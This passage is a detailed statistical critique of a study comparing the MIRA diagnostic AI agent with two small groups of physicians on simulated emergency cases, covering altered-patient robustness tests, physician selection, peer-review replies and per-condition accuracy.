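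With the unaltered patient, MIRA diagnosed 75 of the 80 cases correctly. The results for the altered versions were these:

| Change to the patient | Correct (of 80) | Accuracy | Right before, now wrong | Wrong before, now right | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75 | 94% | | | | |
| Different sex | 67 | 84% | 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.129 |
| Insists on being healthy | 69 | 86% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.547 |
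| Friend with cancer | 70 | 88% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.547 |
| French only | 70 | 88% | 6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.547 |
| German only | 71 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.344 | 0.688 |
| Anxious | 74 | 92% | 4 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the change had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With six comparisons, one can easily fall below 0.05 by chance, so the team corrected for the number of tests, and none of the drops was significant after that.

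In the reply to the referee, Kather described this as no performance degradation. That goes too far, since accuracy fell in all six versions and the test could detect only large drops. In the "sex bias" version, a fall of ten percentage points was not statistically significant after correction. With one diagnosis changing from wrong to right, 11 would have had to change from right to wrong for the result to be significant, a net fall of 12.5 points. The test would usually have missed a real drop of five or six points.

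The drops may also be partly due to chance. MIRA scored 94% on the unaltered cases, well above its 88.9% on the full set, while the six altered versions average 87.7%. If MIRA's baseline score was high by chance, later runs would tend to score lower even with the same patient. A second unaltered run would have helped to separate chance from a real effect, but the published comparison has only one baseline.

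The "sex bias" result is particularly hard to interpret. The team changed what the patient told the doctor, but the examination findings and test results still came from the original record. A scan report could therefore describe a uterus in a patient who had claimed to be a man. MIRA may have made more mistakes because of these contradictions rather than because it treats men and women differently. It still got all ten appendicitis cases right, though these might be expected to cause the most trouble because doctors can confuse appendicitis with gynaecological disease. The new errors were in cholecystitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia and urinary tract infection.

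Overall, the changes to the simulated patient affected the diagnosis of cholecystitis most. MIRA correctly diagnosed all ten cases at baseline but only six when the patient kept mentioning the friend with cancer. Ten cases are too few to establish an effect, but this kind of distraction could mislead a doctor too. The physicians weren't tested on the altered patients, so we can't tell whether their accuracy would have dropped more or less than MIRA's.

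A language model may also act such a part poorly. Schmidgall and colleagues added similar instructions to their simulated doctors and patients, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by at most four points. But in 25 of 215 conversations designed to show gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to play the part. They concluded that it might be a poor model of human bias, so the small drop may partly reflect weak acting. Refusals seem less likely with MIRA's patients, because their instructions asked for anxiety, denial or a foreign language rather than prejudice, but weak acting would still make the test too easy.

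Kather offered these experiments as a way to disrupt the suspected orderliness of the patient's story, but they disrupt it only slightly. A patient who is anxious or speaks French still answers from the same written history, with the same symptoms and order of events. Only the patient who denies being ill comes close to giving an unreliable history, and even that patient must report the documented symptoms when the doctor asks about them.

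A more direct test would make the patient agent forget symptoms, give vague dates and change its answers, and measure how quickly accuracy falls. Kather's team suggests that others run such experiments with the released code. The referee who raised the objection accepted the additional tests as evidence that the patient agent was robust, but still thought only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation.

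## Who the physicians were and how they were tested

Two separate groups of physicians worked through the same 311 cases as MIRA. The mixed-seniority group had four residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and two specialists. The board-certified group had four physicians who had completed specialist training.

| | Mixed-seniority group | Board-certified group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 4 residents, 2 specialists | 4 specialists |
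| When they took part | Before the team submitted the article | During peer review |
| Average cases per physician | 52 | 78 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 311) | 221–223 (71.1–71.7%) | 243 (78.1%) |

### Four specialists scored 78.1%, not six physicians

According to Nature Asia's press release, six physicians "across specialities" scored 78.1%. News outlets repeated this. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, for example, reports that MIRA scored about 87% and "a panel of six doctors" scored 78%.

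The case counts in the supplement by Kather rule out a score of 78.1% for the six physicians. In the comparison with the four specialists, MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the specialist alone in 18, a lead of 30. MIRA got 273 cases right (87.8%), so the specialists got 243 right (78.1%). MIRA's lead over the six physicians was 50 cases. If MIRA again got 273 right, the physicians got 223 right (71.7%). The reported 71.1% (221 cases) fits a total of 271 for MIRA. Either way, the physicians would have needed at least 20 more correct diagnoses to reach 78.1%.

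The mistake may come from the first version of the article. According to a referee, its abstract described MIRA as "significantly outperforming six human physicians", which was accurate when those six were the only group. The press release could have combined the old number of physicians with the new score.

Other accounts are more accurate. pharmaphorum mentions both a mixed-experience and a board-certified group, and TU Dresden refers to comparison "groups". Roupen Odabashian, in *MIRA AI Agent in Clinical Care and Hospital Decision Making*, pairs the 78.1% with board-certified physicians. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, describes the comparison group as four board-certified physicians and calls it very small.

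The 78.1% score comes from four specialists, not from the six physicians, most of whom were trainees. Readers who attribute it to the six may conclude that MIRA beat only junior doctors. A specialist score is harder to beat, but because this one comes from four people rather than six, it is a less certain guide to how other specialists would do.

### Why the team recruited a second group

The first version of the article compared MIRA only with the six physicians and presented them as a "particularly challenging comparative standard". All three referees who wrote reports objected.

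One pointed out that none of the six was a board-certified emergency physician. Another thought that residents' performance would naturally vary, and that the group did not represent the emergency physicians or experienced internists who usually handle such cases. A third, a surgeon, noted that some of the residents had very little experience and that the article gave no other evidence of the physicians' quality.

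Kather responded by recruiting four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience, including in emergency departments. They went through all 311 cases, and their results became the main comparison with MIRA. The team moved most of the original group's results to the supplementary material.

The new physicians did not know which conditions were in the test. The team had kept its code private partly to prevent them from finding out, because the accompanying documentation explained how the target diagnoses were selected.

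The referees welcomed the change, and one wrote that it "significantly strengthens the work". That seems right, because without the second group the only human score would have come mostly from trainees. The specialists also got at least 20 more cases right than the mixed group, which is modest evidence that clinical experience improves performance in the simulation. But each group was so small that one or two unusually good or bad performers could have produced much of that difference.

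Kather's replies don't give the specialty of each of the four physicians, although a surgeon and an internist would be more familiar with different parts of this case mix. They also don't make clear whether the 7 to 11 years of experience include specialist training. That training usually takes five or six years in Germany, so if it is included, some of the four may have qualified as specialists quite recently.

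### Was either group typical of an emergency department?

The first referee asked for board-certified emergency physicians. Kather answered that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine. The senior doctors who supervise emergency care there are specialists in fields such as internal medicine, surgery or anaesthesiology.

Residents do most of the daily work in German emergency departments, managing patients largely on their own with a senior doctor available for advice. In different replies, Kather described them as one to three, two to three or two to four years into their training. Kather therefore argued that four residents and two specialists were a realistic sample of the doctors a patient would meet there, but accepted that other countries do things differently.

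This is a good defence of including residents, but it doesn't make the group's score a good estimate of how a German emergency department performs. The residents in the study had to decide each case alone, whereas a resident who is unsure about a real patient can call a senior colleague.

The patients also came from a hospital in the US, which certifies specialists in emergency medicine. Neither group of physicians included any of these specialists, whom the referee had in mind. The team could have looked for them abroad, though this would have made recruitment harder. The study therefore shows how MIRA compared with four experienced specialists who had done emergency work, but not how it would compare with emergency-medicine specialists.

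### Which cases each physician saw

Each case went to only one physician from each group. The 78.1% therefore combines the individual answers of four doctors working on different patients. The word "panel" in the news reports is misleading because it suggests that several doctors discussed each patient and agreed on an answer.

One referee asked for a panel of experienced clinicians. Kather replied that combining several doctors' answers about the same patient would be unrealistic in emergency practice and would complicate the other measurements. The first point is fair, since one doctor usually makes the initial assessment. But giving some cases to all four specialists, without combining their answers, would have shown how often they disagreed. Because each physician had different cases, it's hard to tell whether one with a low score was less skilled or had harder patients.

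The 311 cases were a subset of the 574 that MIRA diagnosed:

| Condition | Available | Used with physicians | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 45 | 35% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Urinary tract infection | 49 | 45 | 92% |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Appendicitis | 148 | 43 | 29% |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 42 | 81% |
| Pneumonia | 29 | 26 | 90% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 21 | 91% |
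| Total | 574 | 311 | 54% |

Because of this even spread, the physicians saw an unusual mix of patients. If the cases were divided equally, each board-certified physician would have seen about eleven patients with each of the six most frequent conditions and about five with pancreatic cancer. Among 78 ordinary emergency patients, far fewer than eleven would have a pulmonary embolism.

The physicians had no list of the eight conditions, but they may well have noticed that the same few diagnoses kept coming up, which could have helped them with later cases. MIRA handled each case in a separate conversation, so it could not notice this pattern.

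### What the physicians did on screen

The physicians used a graphical interface the team designed to resemble ordinary hospital software. Each case opened with the patient's main complaint, and the physician then questioned the patient agent by text chat.

A menu next to the chat listed the available tools. When the physician chose one, tick boxes or text fields appeared below it for the details, such as which blood values to measure. The results appeared as text in the chat. To finish, the physician opened the admission tool, entered a diagnosis and saved the case.

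In real hospital software, doctors normally order common blood tests in panels, so a single click on "full blood count" requests a whole set of values. The study's form had no panels, and the physicians had to pick from about 250 separate values. According to Kather, the team left panels out because one click would have added many values at once and made a physician's choices look closer to the original hospital's than they were.

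Having to tick a separate box for each blood value makes sense for measuring which tests a doctor considers necessary, but it makes the form slow to use. The real hospital had recorded about 36 blood values per case in the first 24 hours. A physician would have had to tick about 36 boxes to request them all, or roughly 2,800 over 78 cases. MIRA could list them all in a single request.

### Were the conditions identical?

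The first version of the article said the physicians worked "under conditions identical to those available to the AI agent", and Kather repeated this in his replies. That description is true of the information available to the physicians and MIRA.

The surgeon who refereed the article thought this did not address the problem, which was that the physicians' task "was not representative of actual medicine" and was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Better performance on it would not show that MIRA was better at doctors' actual work, which involves much more than using a computer.

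Kather agreed that medicine involves much more than this, but said the study was deliberately limited to work in the electronic record, where emergency physicians spend a substantial share of their time. He denied that the environment favoured MIRA, saying that MIRA and the physicians had the same tools and underlying software, and that only MIRA was limited to 20 conversational turns.

This reply is stronger on access to information than on the referee's objection. Working only in text is a large handicap for a physician but not for MIRA. The turn limit does restrict MIRA, but it would affect the result only if MIRA often needed more than 20 turns.

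MIRA also had written instructions to order a comprehensive set of tests. The supplement includes no similar instructions for the physicians, who might have ordered more tests if they had received them.

Language may have been another disadvantage. The case records are in English, and the patient agent plays a patient in Boston. If the physicians worked in Germany, as Kather's replies imply, most of them probably took histories and read reports in a second language. Kather doesn't discuss this in the replies.

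### Signs that the physicians took shortcuts

The treatment results suggest that the physicians did not always work as they would with a real patient. The team had asked them to prescribe the patient's regular medicines individually, but some wrote "continue home medications" instead, and many lists were incomplete. Even when the team counted that phrase as a complete list, the board-certified group documented 12.5% of the medicines on the reference lists and the mixed-seniority group 18.1%, compared with 95.2% for MIRA.

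A referee wondered whether the simulation had given the physicians too little information. Kather thought this unlikely, because they could have asked the patient agent for the medicine list, as MIRA did. He attributed the gap to emergency doctors' habit of dealing with urgent problems first and often leaving the full list to colleagues on the ward. He agreed that this result measures how complete the documentation was, not clinical skill.

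That explanation is plausible for medicine lists, but less so for pain relief. In 38 appendicitis cases that the team checked against treatment guidelines, the board-certified physicians prescribed a suitable painkiller in only 9, compared with 35 for MIRA. Experienced specialists are unlikely to leave three-quarters of their real appendicitis patients without one, so they probably saw the diagnosis as the main task and put less effort into the accompanying orders.

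This doesn't prove that they also rushed the diagnosis, but in 36 of the 311 cases, MIRA requested the physical examination and the board-certified physician did not, although the tool required no details. The physicians also requested fewer blood values than MIRA. Some of this may have been good judgement, since doctors learn to avoid unnecessary tests, and some may have been due to fatigue or the knowledge that no real patient would suffer from a missed finding.

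If the physicians put in less effort than they would at work, 78.1% underestimates how well they diagnose real patients. The published results are not enough to estimate the size of any such effect.

### No one surveyed the physicians about realism

The physicians could have helped to settle how realistic the test was. The first referee asked the team to survey them afterwards, so that they could rate the realism of the patient's dialogue, the available tools and the flow of information from 1 to 10, and describe the biggest differences from their normal work.

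Kather agreed that surveying the physicians would be useful but did not do it. He said that doing so afterward carried a high risk of recall bias, meaning the physicians might misremember the experience. The team listed the missing survey as a limitation and plans to include one in future studies.

Recall bias is a reasonable concern for the original six physicians, who had finished before the referee asked for a survey. It's a much weaker reason for not surveying the four specialists. The referee had requested the survey and the new group in the same report, so the team could have given each specialist a short questionnaire after their last case.

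Kather also argued that the ten physicians' success in completing the task was "strong implicit validation of the simulation's fidelity". Their results show that doctors could use the interface and reach a diagnosis in most cases, but not that the simulation was realistic. The physicians could have finished every case even if they found the blood-test form tedious and the patient nothing like a real one.

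## How large the difference was and how certain it is

MIRA correctly diagnosed 30 more of the 311 shared cases than the four board-certified physicians did, a lead of 9.6 percentage points. A lead that large is very unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were included. It is much harder to tell how much the lead depends on which four physicians took part.

### Comparing two answers to the same case

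MIRA and one of the four physicians each diagnosed every patient, so the team could compare their answers case by case. Only the discordant cases, in which one was right and the other wrong, help show who did better, because in all the other cases both were right or both were wrong.

The supplement by Kather reports 48 cases in which only MIRA was right and 18 in which only the physician was. The other numbers in this table follow from MIRA's score of 87.8%:

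| | Physician right | Physician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 | 273 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 243 | 68 | 311 |

The lead is 48 − 18 = 30 cases, regardless of how the other 245 divide between "both right" and "both wrong". The number of these other cases does affect the lead as a share of all patients. Thirty cases out of 311 is 9.6 percentage points, but 30 out of 3,000 would be one point.

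MIRA made 44% fewer errors than the physicians (38 versus 68). Out of every 100 patients, MIRA correctly diagnosed about 15 whom the physicians got wrong, but misdiagnosed about 6 whom the physicians got right.

Some patients were hard for both MIRA and the physicians. The physicians missed 20 of the 38 cases that MIRA missed (53%), but only 48 of the 273 that MIRA got right (18%). Giving both the same patients helps because, with separate sets, one side could have received more of the hard cases by chance.

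### Could the lead be luck?

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a split such as 48 to 18 could easily arise by chance. It starts from the assumption that MIRA and the physicians are equally accurate, so MIRA and the physician are equally likely to be the one who was right in each discordant case.

If a fair coin is tossed 66 times, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 48 to 18, in either direction, is about 1 in 3,500. This is the p-value of 0.0003 in the supplement. It doesn't mean there is only a 0.03% chance that MIRA and the physicians are equally accurate.

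The p-value for this result would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 for up to 174 tests, even under the strictest common correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. One referee's concern that a study with so many outcomes would produce some false positives therefore doesn't undermine this result.

The difference would also remain statistically significant after a fair number of marking errors. If the LLM judge had wrongly accepted MIRA's answer in 14 of the 48 cases that only MIRA got right, the split would be 34 to 18, with a p-value of about 0.04. MIRA's lead would shrink to 16 cases, or about 5 percentage points.

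The supplement gives the size of the effect as a paired odds ratio, which is the number of cases only MIRA got right divided by the number only the physician got right, or 48 / 18 = 2.67. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.52 to 4.87, which means that MIRA's true share of the cases only one side got right could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The interval excludes 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

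MIRA was 1.12 times as accurate as the physicians (87.8% against 78.1%), not 2.67 times as accurate. The odds ratio of 2.67 leaves out the 225 cases that both got right, so it makes the difference look larger than it would to a patient.

The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret, and the counts are enough to calculate an approximate interval for it. The standard error, which measures how much the lead would typically vary from one set of 311 cases to another, is:

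√(48 + 18 − 30² / 311) / 311 = 0.0255, or about 2.6 points

The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points, or 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed lead. Ignoring the pairing, as if MIRA and the physicians had seen different patients, would widen the interval to about 4 to 16 points.

### The lead over the mixed-seniority group

Against the original six physicians, most of them still in training, the split was even more uneven:

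| | Board-certified group | Mixed-seniority group |
|---|---|---|
| Only MIRA right | 48 | 64 |
| Only the physician right | 18 | 14 |
| Same outcome | 245 | 233 |
| MIRA's lead | 30 cases | 50 cases |
| Lead in points, with ordinary 95% interval | 9.6 (5 to 15) | 16.1 (11 to 21) |
| Paired odds ratio, with 95% interval | 2.67 (1.52 to 4.87) | 4.57 (2.54 to 8.83) |
| p-value | 0.0003 | below 0.000001 |

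MIRA's lead over the six physicians is 50 cases whether they got 221 right, which is the reported 71.1%, or 223 (71.7%), which would be their total if MIRA again got 273. Kather doesn't explain the two-case difference.

Both comparisons use the same 311 patients and essentially the same set of MIRA's answers, so they don't independently confirm each other. If these patients happened to suit MIRA, that would have helped it against both groups.

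On the same patients, MIRA's lead was about 6 points smaller against the specialists than against the other group of physicians, so the size of the lead depends on who the physicians are.

### Four people gave the 311 answers

All the calculations so far treat the 311 cases as independent. This is reasonable for the patients but not for the physicians, because each of the four diagnosed about 78 cases. A doctor who tends to skip the physical examination, or who rarely considers a blood clot, will repeat that habit in many cases. Seventy-eight answers from one doctor therefore provide less information about doctors in general than one answer from each of 78 doctors.

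Kather's supplement gives no individual scores, so it's impossible to tell how much MIRA's lead varied from one physician to another. Suppose, with invented figures, that all four physicians scored close to 78%. MIRA would then have led each of them by about 10 points. But if three had scored 84% and one 60%, the average would still be 78%, and MIRA would have led those three by only about 4 points.

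Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which here is how much more alike MIRA's lead is in two cases from the same physician than in two cases from different physicians. If each physician sees *m* cases, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), so even a tiny correlation matters when *m* is large. With 78 cases per physician and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is √(1 + 77 × 0.02) = 1.59, and the interval widens from 5–15 points to about 2–18 points.

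The value of 0.02 is an assumption, chosen for illustration. These are the intervals for several possible values:

| Assumed correlation | How much MIRA's true lead varies between physicians (standard deviation) | 95% interval for the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5 to 15 points |
| 0.01 | 4.5 points | 3 to 16 points |
| 0.02 | 6.4 points | 2 to 18 points |
| 0.05 | 10 points | −1 to 21 points |

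The interval reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.035, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points between doctors (middle column). It seems entirely possible that experienced doctors would differ by that much on an unfamiliar computer task.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the correlation as known. An analyst could estimate the correlation from the four scores if they were public, but four scores would give a poor estimate. The usual remedy is to widen the interval by replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18. If the estimated correlation were 0.02, the interval would then run from about −3 to 23 points.

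A cruder calculation, which counts each physician as a single observation, leads to a similar conclusion. Even if MIRA beat each of the four physicians on that physician's own cases, the result would not be statistically significant, however large the margins. If each comparison were a coin toss, either MIRA or the physicians would win all four 1 time in 8.

MIRA's lead over the mixed-seniority group is more certain. With six physicians, about 52 cases each and the same assumed correlation of 0.02, the interval is about 9 to 24 points. It would reach zero only if MIRA's lead varied between physicians with a standard deviation of about 19 points. That would be a very large spread, even though a group of residents and specialists may well vary more than a group of specialists.

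### More cases would not have solved this

The team did allow for related observations in a separate experiment on whether to admit patients or send them home, which used 40 pulmonary embolism cases made from ten templates, with four versions of each. MIRA correctly sent home 14 of the 20 patients (70%) who didn't need a hospital bed. The team preferred a 95% interval of 43% to 94%, which kept the four versions of each template together. The supplement includes a narrower interval of 46% to 88%, which assumes independent cases, "only for transparency".

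The main diagnostic comparison needed a similar adjustment for cases that shared a physician. The published odds ratios and p-values don't include one, and none of the referees asked for it. McNemar's test, which one referee called correct for diagnostic accuracy, accounts for the pairing of patients but not for which physician gave each answer.

In the first round of review, the same referee had asked whether all the physicians had seen all the cases. Kather defended the design's validity partly by pointing out that its 311 cases were nearly twice the 159 in a well-known study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system. But adding cases can't make up for having too few physicians. If MIRA's lead varies between physicians as much as a correlation of 0.02 implies, four physicians would leave an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, however many cases they saw. Twenty physicians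 sharing the same 311 cases, about 16 each, would have given an interval of roughly 4 to 15 points without making any more diagnoses in total.

The journal's editors asked why the sample sizes were sufficient and how the team had controlled for other variables. Kather replied that the team had not formally calculated a sample size because it had used every eligible case in a fixed set. Kather also wrote that the design controlled for the other variables, since MIRA and the physicians assessed the same patients with the same information. This is a good answer for differences between patients, such as age or other illnesses, but it doesn't address differences between physicians. Kather also did not explain in the reply why the team chose four physicians.

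MIRA's 311 answers also came from a single source, but this isn't the same kind of problem because the question is how accurate MIRA itself is. Its results don't need to generalise to other AI agents, whereas the four physicians' results are of interest mainly for what they suggest about other doctors.

### From these four physicians to others

**MIRA beat these physicians on these cases, 273 to 243.** This is a count, so it needs no statistical test, and only a large number of marking errors could reverse it. The ordinary interval of 5 to 15 points estimates MIRA's lead over the same four doctors on more patients selected in the same way. The p-value of 0.0003 is strong evidence that MIRA would still be ahead on those patients.

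TU Dresden's announcement keeps to this claim, saying that MIRA had "higher diagnostic accuracy than the physician comparison groups" in retrospective simulations. In some of the replies, Kather more cautiously describes MIRA's performance across the study's tasks as comparable to that of physicians, which understates the result for diagnosis alone.

MIRA would probably beat similar physicians on the same task, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 0.0003 suggests. The best estimate is a lead of about 10 points. Allowing for differences between doctors, the plausible range runs from almost no lead, or even a slight deficit, to a lead of about 20 points. MIRA also did much better than the six other doctors in the mixed-seniority group, which adds some support, though four of them had less experience.

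Even the wider intervals assume that the four were a representative sample of similar specialists. Kather doesn't describe in the replies how the team found them. Doctors who agree to work through 78 simulated cases may be unusually interested in AI or have more time than their colleagues, and no formula can correct for that.

The study can't establish that MIRA would beat physicians in general. One referee wrote that the choice of the original six physicians "does not allow for generalizable claims about surpassing 'human physicians'", and asked for the abstract to mention only a cohort of six physicians in a simulated environment. Kather changed the wording. Adding four specialists made the comparison fairer, but ten people from two small groups can't represent a profession that differs so much by country, specialty and experience.

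Topol calls the improvement in diagnostic accuracy "clear", but also pointed out that the comparison group was small. The description is fair for the doctors who took part.

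## Which conditions produced the difference

MIRA correctly diagnosed 30 more cases than the board-certified physicians did, and pancreatitis, urinary tract infection, appendicitis and pneumonia account for 24 of that difference. MIRA was most accurate on appendicitis and pancreatitis. It was least accurate on pneumonia and urinary tract infection, but the physicians were even less accurate on both.

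MIRA's "strongest" conditions can be those it diagnosed correctly most often or those in which it outscored the physicians by the most. One explanation of the result is that MIRA did best in conditions where test results are clear, such as pancreatitis, appendicitis, pancreatic cancer and pneumonia. Pneumonia was among its strongest conditions only by the size of its lead over the physicians, and pancreatic cancer was not among them by either measure.

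### How accurate MIRA was in each condition

The Decoder reports that MIRA's accuracy was 98.6% for appendicitis, 92.3% for pancreatitis, 77.6% for urinary tract infection and 72.4% for pneumonia. These percentages are consistent with the full set of 574 cases, where they correspond to 146 of 148, 48 of 52, 38 of 49 and 21 of 29. If MIRA got 510 cases right overall, it got 257 of the 296 cases (87%) right across the other four conditions, which were cholecystitis, pulmonary embolism, diverticulitis and pancreatic cancer.

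The supplement by Kather doesn't report accuracy by condition for the 311 shared cases, but it can be calculated from two tables. One lists the discordant cases, and the other compares treatment in a smaller group of patients, apparently those whom both MIRA and the physician had diagnosed correctly. Adding the counts from the two tables gives the number of correct diagnoses for MIRA and for the physicians. The treatment table leaves out pancreatic cancer, so the figures for that condition come from subtracting the other conditions from the overall totals.

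| Condition | Cases | MIRA right | Board-certified physicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 43 (100%) | 38 (88%) |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 40 (95%) | 33 (79%) |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 41 (91%) | 40 (89%) |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 39 (89%) | 36 (82%) |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 38 (84%) | 36 (80%) |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 20 (77%) | 15 (58%) |
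| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 34 (76%) | 27 (60%) |
| Total | 311 | 273 (88%) | 243 (78%) |

The assumption about the treatment table seems safe, because repeating the calculation with the mixed-seniority group's tables does not change the number of correct MIRA diagnoses for any of the seven conditions those tables cover.

On accuracy alone, the "clear test results" explanation is about half right. Appendicitis and pancreatitis rank at the top for accuracy in both sets of cases, but pneumonia ranks near the bottom in both. Pancreatic cancer ranks in the middle of the shared set, behind pulmonary embolism and diverticulitis.

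### Where the 30 cases came from

The discordant cases show where MIRA gained on the physicians:

| Condition | Only MIRA right | Only the physician right | MIRA's lead | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.039 | 0.31 |
| Urinary tract infection | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Appendicitis | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
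| Diverticulitis | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Cholecystitis | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Urinary tract infection adds as much to the lead as pancreatitis does, although tests for it often leave the diagnosis uncertain. Urinary tract infection and pneumonia together account for 23% of the cases and 40% of the lead.

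Pancreatic cancer added nothing to the difference in diagnostic accuracy. The Decoder lists it among the conditions in which MIRA outperformed doctors, but the diagnostic results don't support this. The split was 3 to 3 against the specialists and only 4 to 3 against the mixed-seniority group.

MIRA's overall lead also depends on the mix of cases, because the lead varies between conditions. Appendicitis and cholecystitis make up a much smaller share of the shared set than of the full set of 574 cases. If the shared set had matched the full set's mix, and MIRA and the physicians had each kept their own accuracy in each condition, MIRA would have scored about 90% and the physicians about 81%. The lead would have been 8.8 points instead of 9.6, so the team's choice of mix had little effect on it.

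### Eight comparisons on small groups

Pancreatitis is the only condition for which the comparison between MIRA and the specialists has a p-value below 0.05. But if MIRA and the physicians were equally good in every condition, and each of the eight tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34).

Kather used Holm's method to correct for multiple tests. It ranks the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The p-value for pancreatitis becomes 0.039 × 8 = 0.31, which is far from significant. None of the other conditions is significant after the correction either.

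MIRA may still have had an advantage in some of these conditions, because the groups were too small to detect most real advantages. In appendicitis, all five discordant cases favored MIRA, but the p-value was still 0.063 before any correction. The overall result of 48 to 18 is strong because it combines small leads from seven conditions.

The difference on pancreatitis was statistically significant against the mixed-seniority group. MIRA alone was correct in 15 cases and the physicians alone in 1, giving a p-value of 0.0005 before correction and 0.004 after it. Appendicitis just missed significance, with a split of 8 to 0 and a corrected p-value of 0.055. MIRA diagnosed 40 of the 42 pancreatitis cases correctly in both comparisons. The gap was wider against the mixed-seniority group because those physicians diagnosed only 26 correctly, compared with 33 for the specialists.

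The differences between conditions could be due to chance. MIRA won 73% of the discordant cases against the specialists. If its true share were 73% in every condition, it would be expected to win about 4 of the 6 discordant cases in pancreatic cancer and 6 or 7 of the 9 in pancreatitis. The actual results are not far from that. A rough chi-squared test of whether the share varied by condition gives a p-value of about 0.6, so the data are compatible with MIRA having the same advantage in every condition.

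One specialist who regularly forgot the decisive blood test could also have caused most of MIRA's lead in pancreatitis, because each specialist saw only ten or eleven of these patients if the team divided them evenly.

Any explanation of why MIRA led in one condition and not in another is therefore tentative. The "clear test results" explanation is still worth checking against what doctors need to make each diagnosis.

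### What settles each diagnosis

MIRA and the physicians read radiologists' reports, not the images. If a report names the disease, whoever ordered the scan only has to copy the diagnosis. Kather doesn't count how often reports did this, so the right-hand column below describes what such reports and results usually contain in ordinary practice.

| Condition | What usually settles it | Does the result name the disease? |
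|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | CT of the lung arteries | Nearly always, since the purpose of the scan is to look for a clot |
| Appendicitis | CT or ultrasound | Often |
| Diverticulitis | CT of the abdomen | Often |
| Cholecystitis | Ultrasound, with pain and signs of inflammation | Often, but sometimes only as a possibility |
| Pneumonia | Chest X-ray or CT, with symptoms of infection | Sometimes, usually as one of several possibilities |
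| Pancreatitis | Lipase, with typical pain | No, the result is a number |
| Urinary tract infection | Urine tests and a culture, with symptoms | No, a culture names a bacterium |
| Pancreatic cancer | CT or MRI, then a tissue sample | A scan usually reports a mass, and the tissue confirms cancer |

Few blood tests indicate a disease as clearly as lipase indicates pancreatitis. Doctors usually diagnose pancreatitis when a patient has typical upper abdominal pain and a lipase value at least three times the upper limit of normal. A scan can replace either of these when there is doubt. Every pancreatitis case in the test had a lipase value available to anyone who requested it.

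Pneumonia is a poor example of a condition with a clear test, although MIRA had one of its larger leads over physicians there. Collapsed lung tissue, fluid and a tumour can all look similar to an infection on a chest image, so radiologists often describe what they see and leave the conclusion to the treating doctor. In the worked example, for instance, the word pneumonia does not appear in the printed part of the CT report.

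Urinary tract infection is an even poorer one. Many older people have bacteria in their urine without being ill, and the treatment guidance that Kather reproduces advises against routinely treating these bacteria in some groups, such as women who are not pregnant. A positive culture therefore counts as an infection only if the symptoms fit.

The simulation made this diagnosis easier in one respect. Bacteria take a day or more to grow in a laboratory, so emergency doctors usually have to decide before the culture is ready. In the simulation, Kather says in the replies to the referees, cultures came back several seconds after they were ordered, like other results. MIRA and the physicians still found the condition hard, even though they could have had a culture result earlier than doctors in a real emergency department would.

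For pulmonary embolism, by contrast, the scan is about as direct a test as any in the study. MIRA diagnosed 91% of cases correctly and the specialists 89%, a difference of only one case.

A clear test result need not give anyone a lead, because everyone can read it. When a report shows a clot in the lung, a resident, a specialist and a language model will all make the same diagnosis. The test can lead to different diagnoses only if one of them orders it and another doesn't. That could have happened in pancreatitis and appendicitis, where the specialists missed nine and five patients. The decisive evidence was probably on file for most of these patients, since a physician who saw all the initial information at once agreed with the hospital's diagnosis in 90 out of 90 cases.

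In pneumonia and urinary tract infection, MIRA may instead have been better than physicians at weighing ambiguous findings, or it may have collected more of them. The counts by condition can't show which explanation is right.

The experiments with altered patients, such as the one who insisted on being healthy, offer another way to test the explanation, at least for accuracy. If a test report settles the diagnosis, a misleading patient should do little harm. These are MIRA's correct diagnoses in the 60 altered runs for each condition, added up from the supplement by Kather:

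| Condition | Unaltered patient (of 10) | Altered patients (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 10 | 60 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 10 | 60 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 10 | 58 |
| Diverticulitis | 9 | 56 |
| Pancreatitis | 10 | 51 |
| Cholecystitis | 10 | 47 |
| Urinary tract infection | 8 | 46 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 43 |

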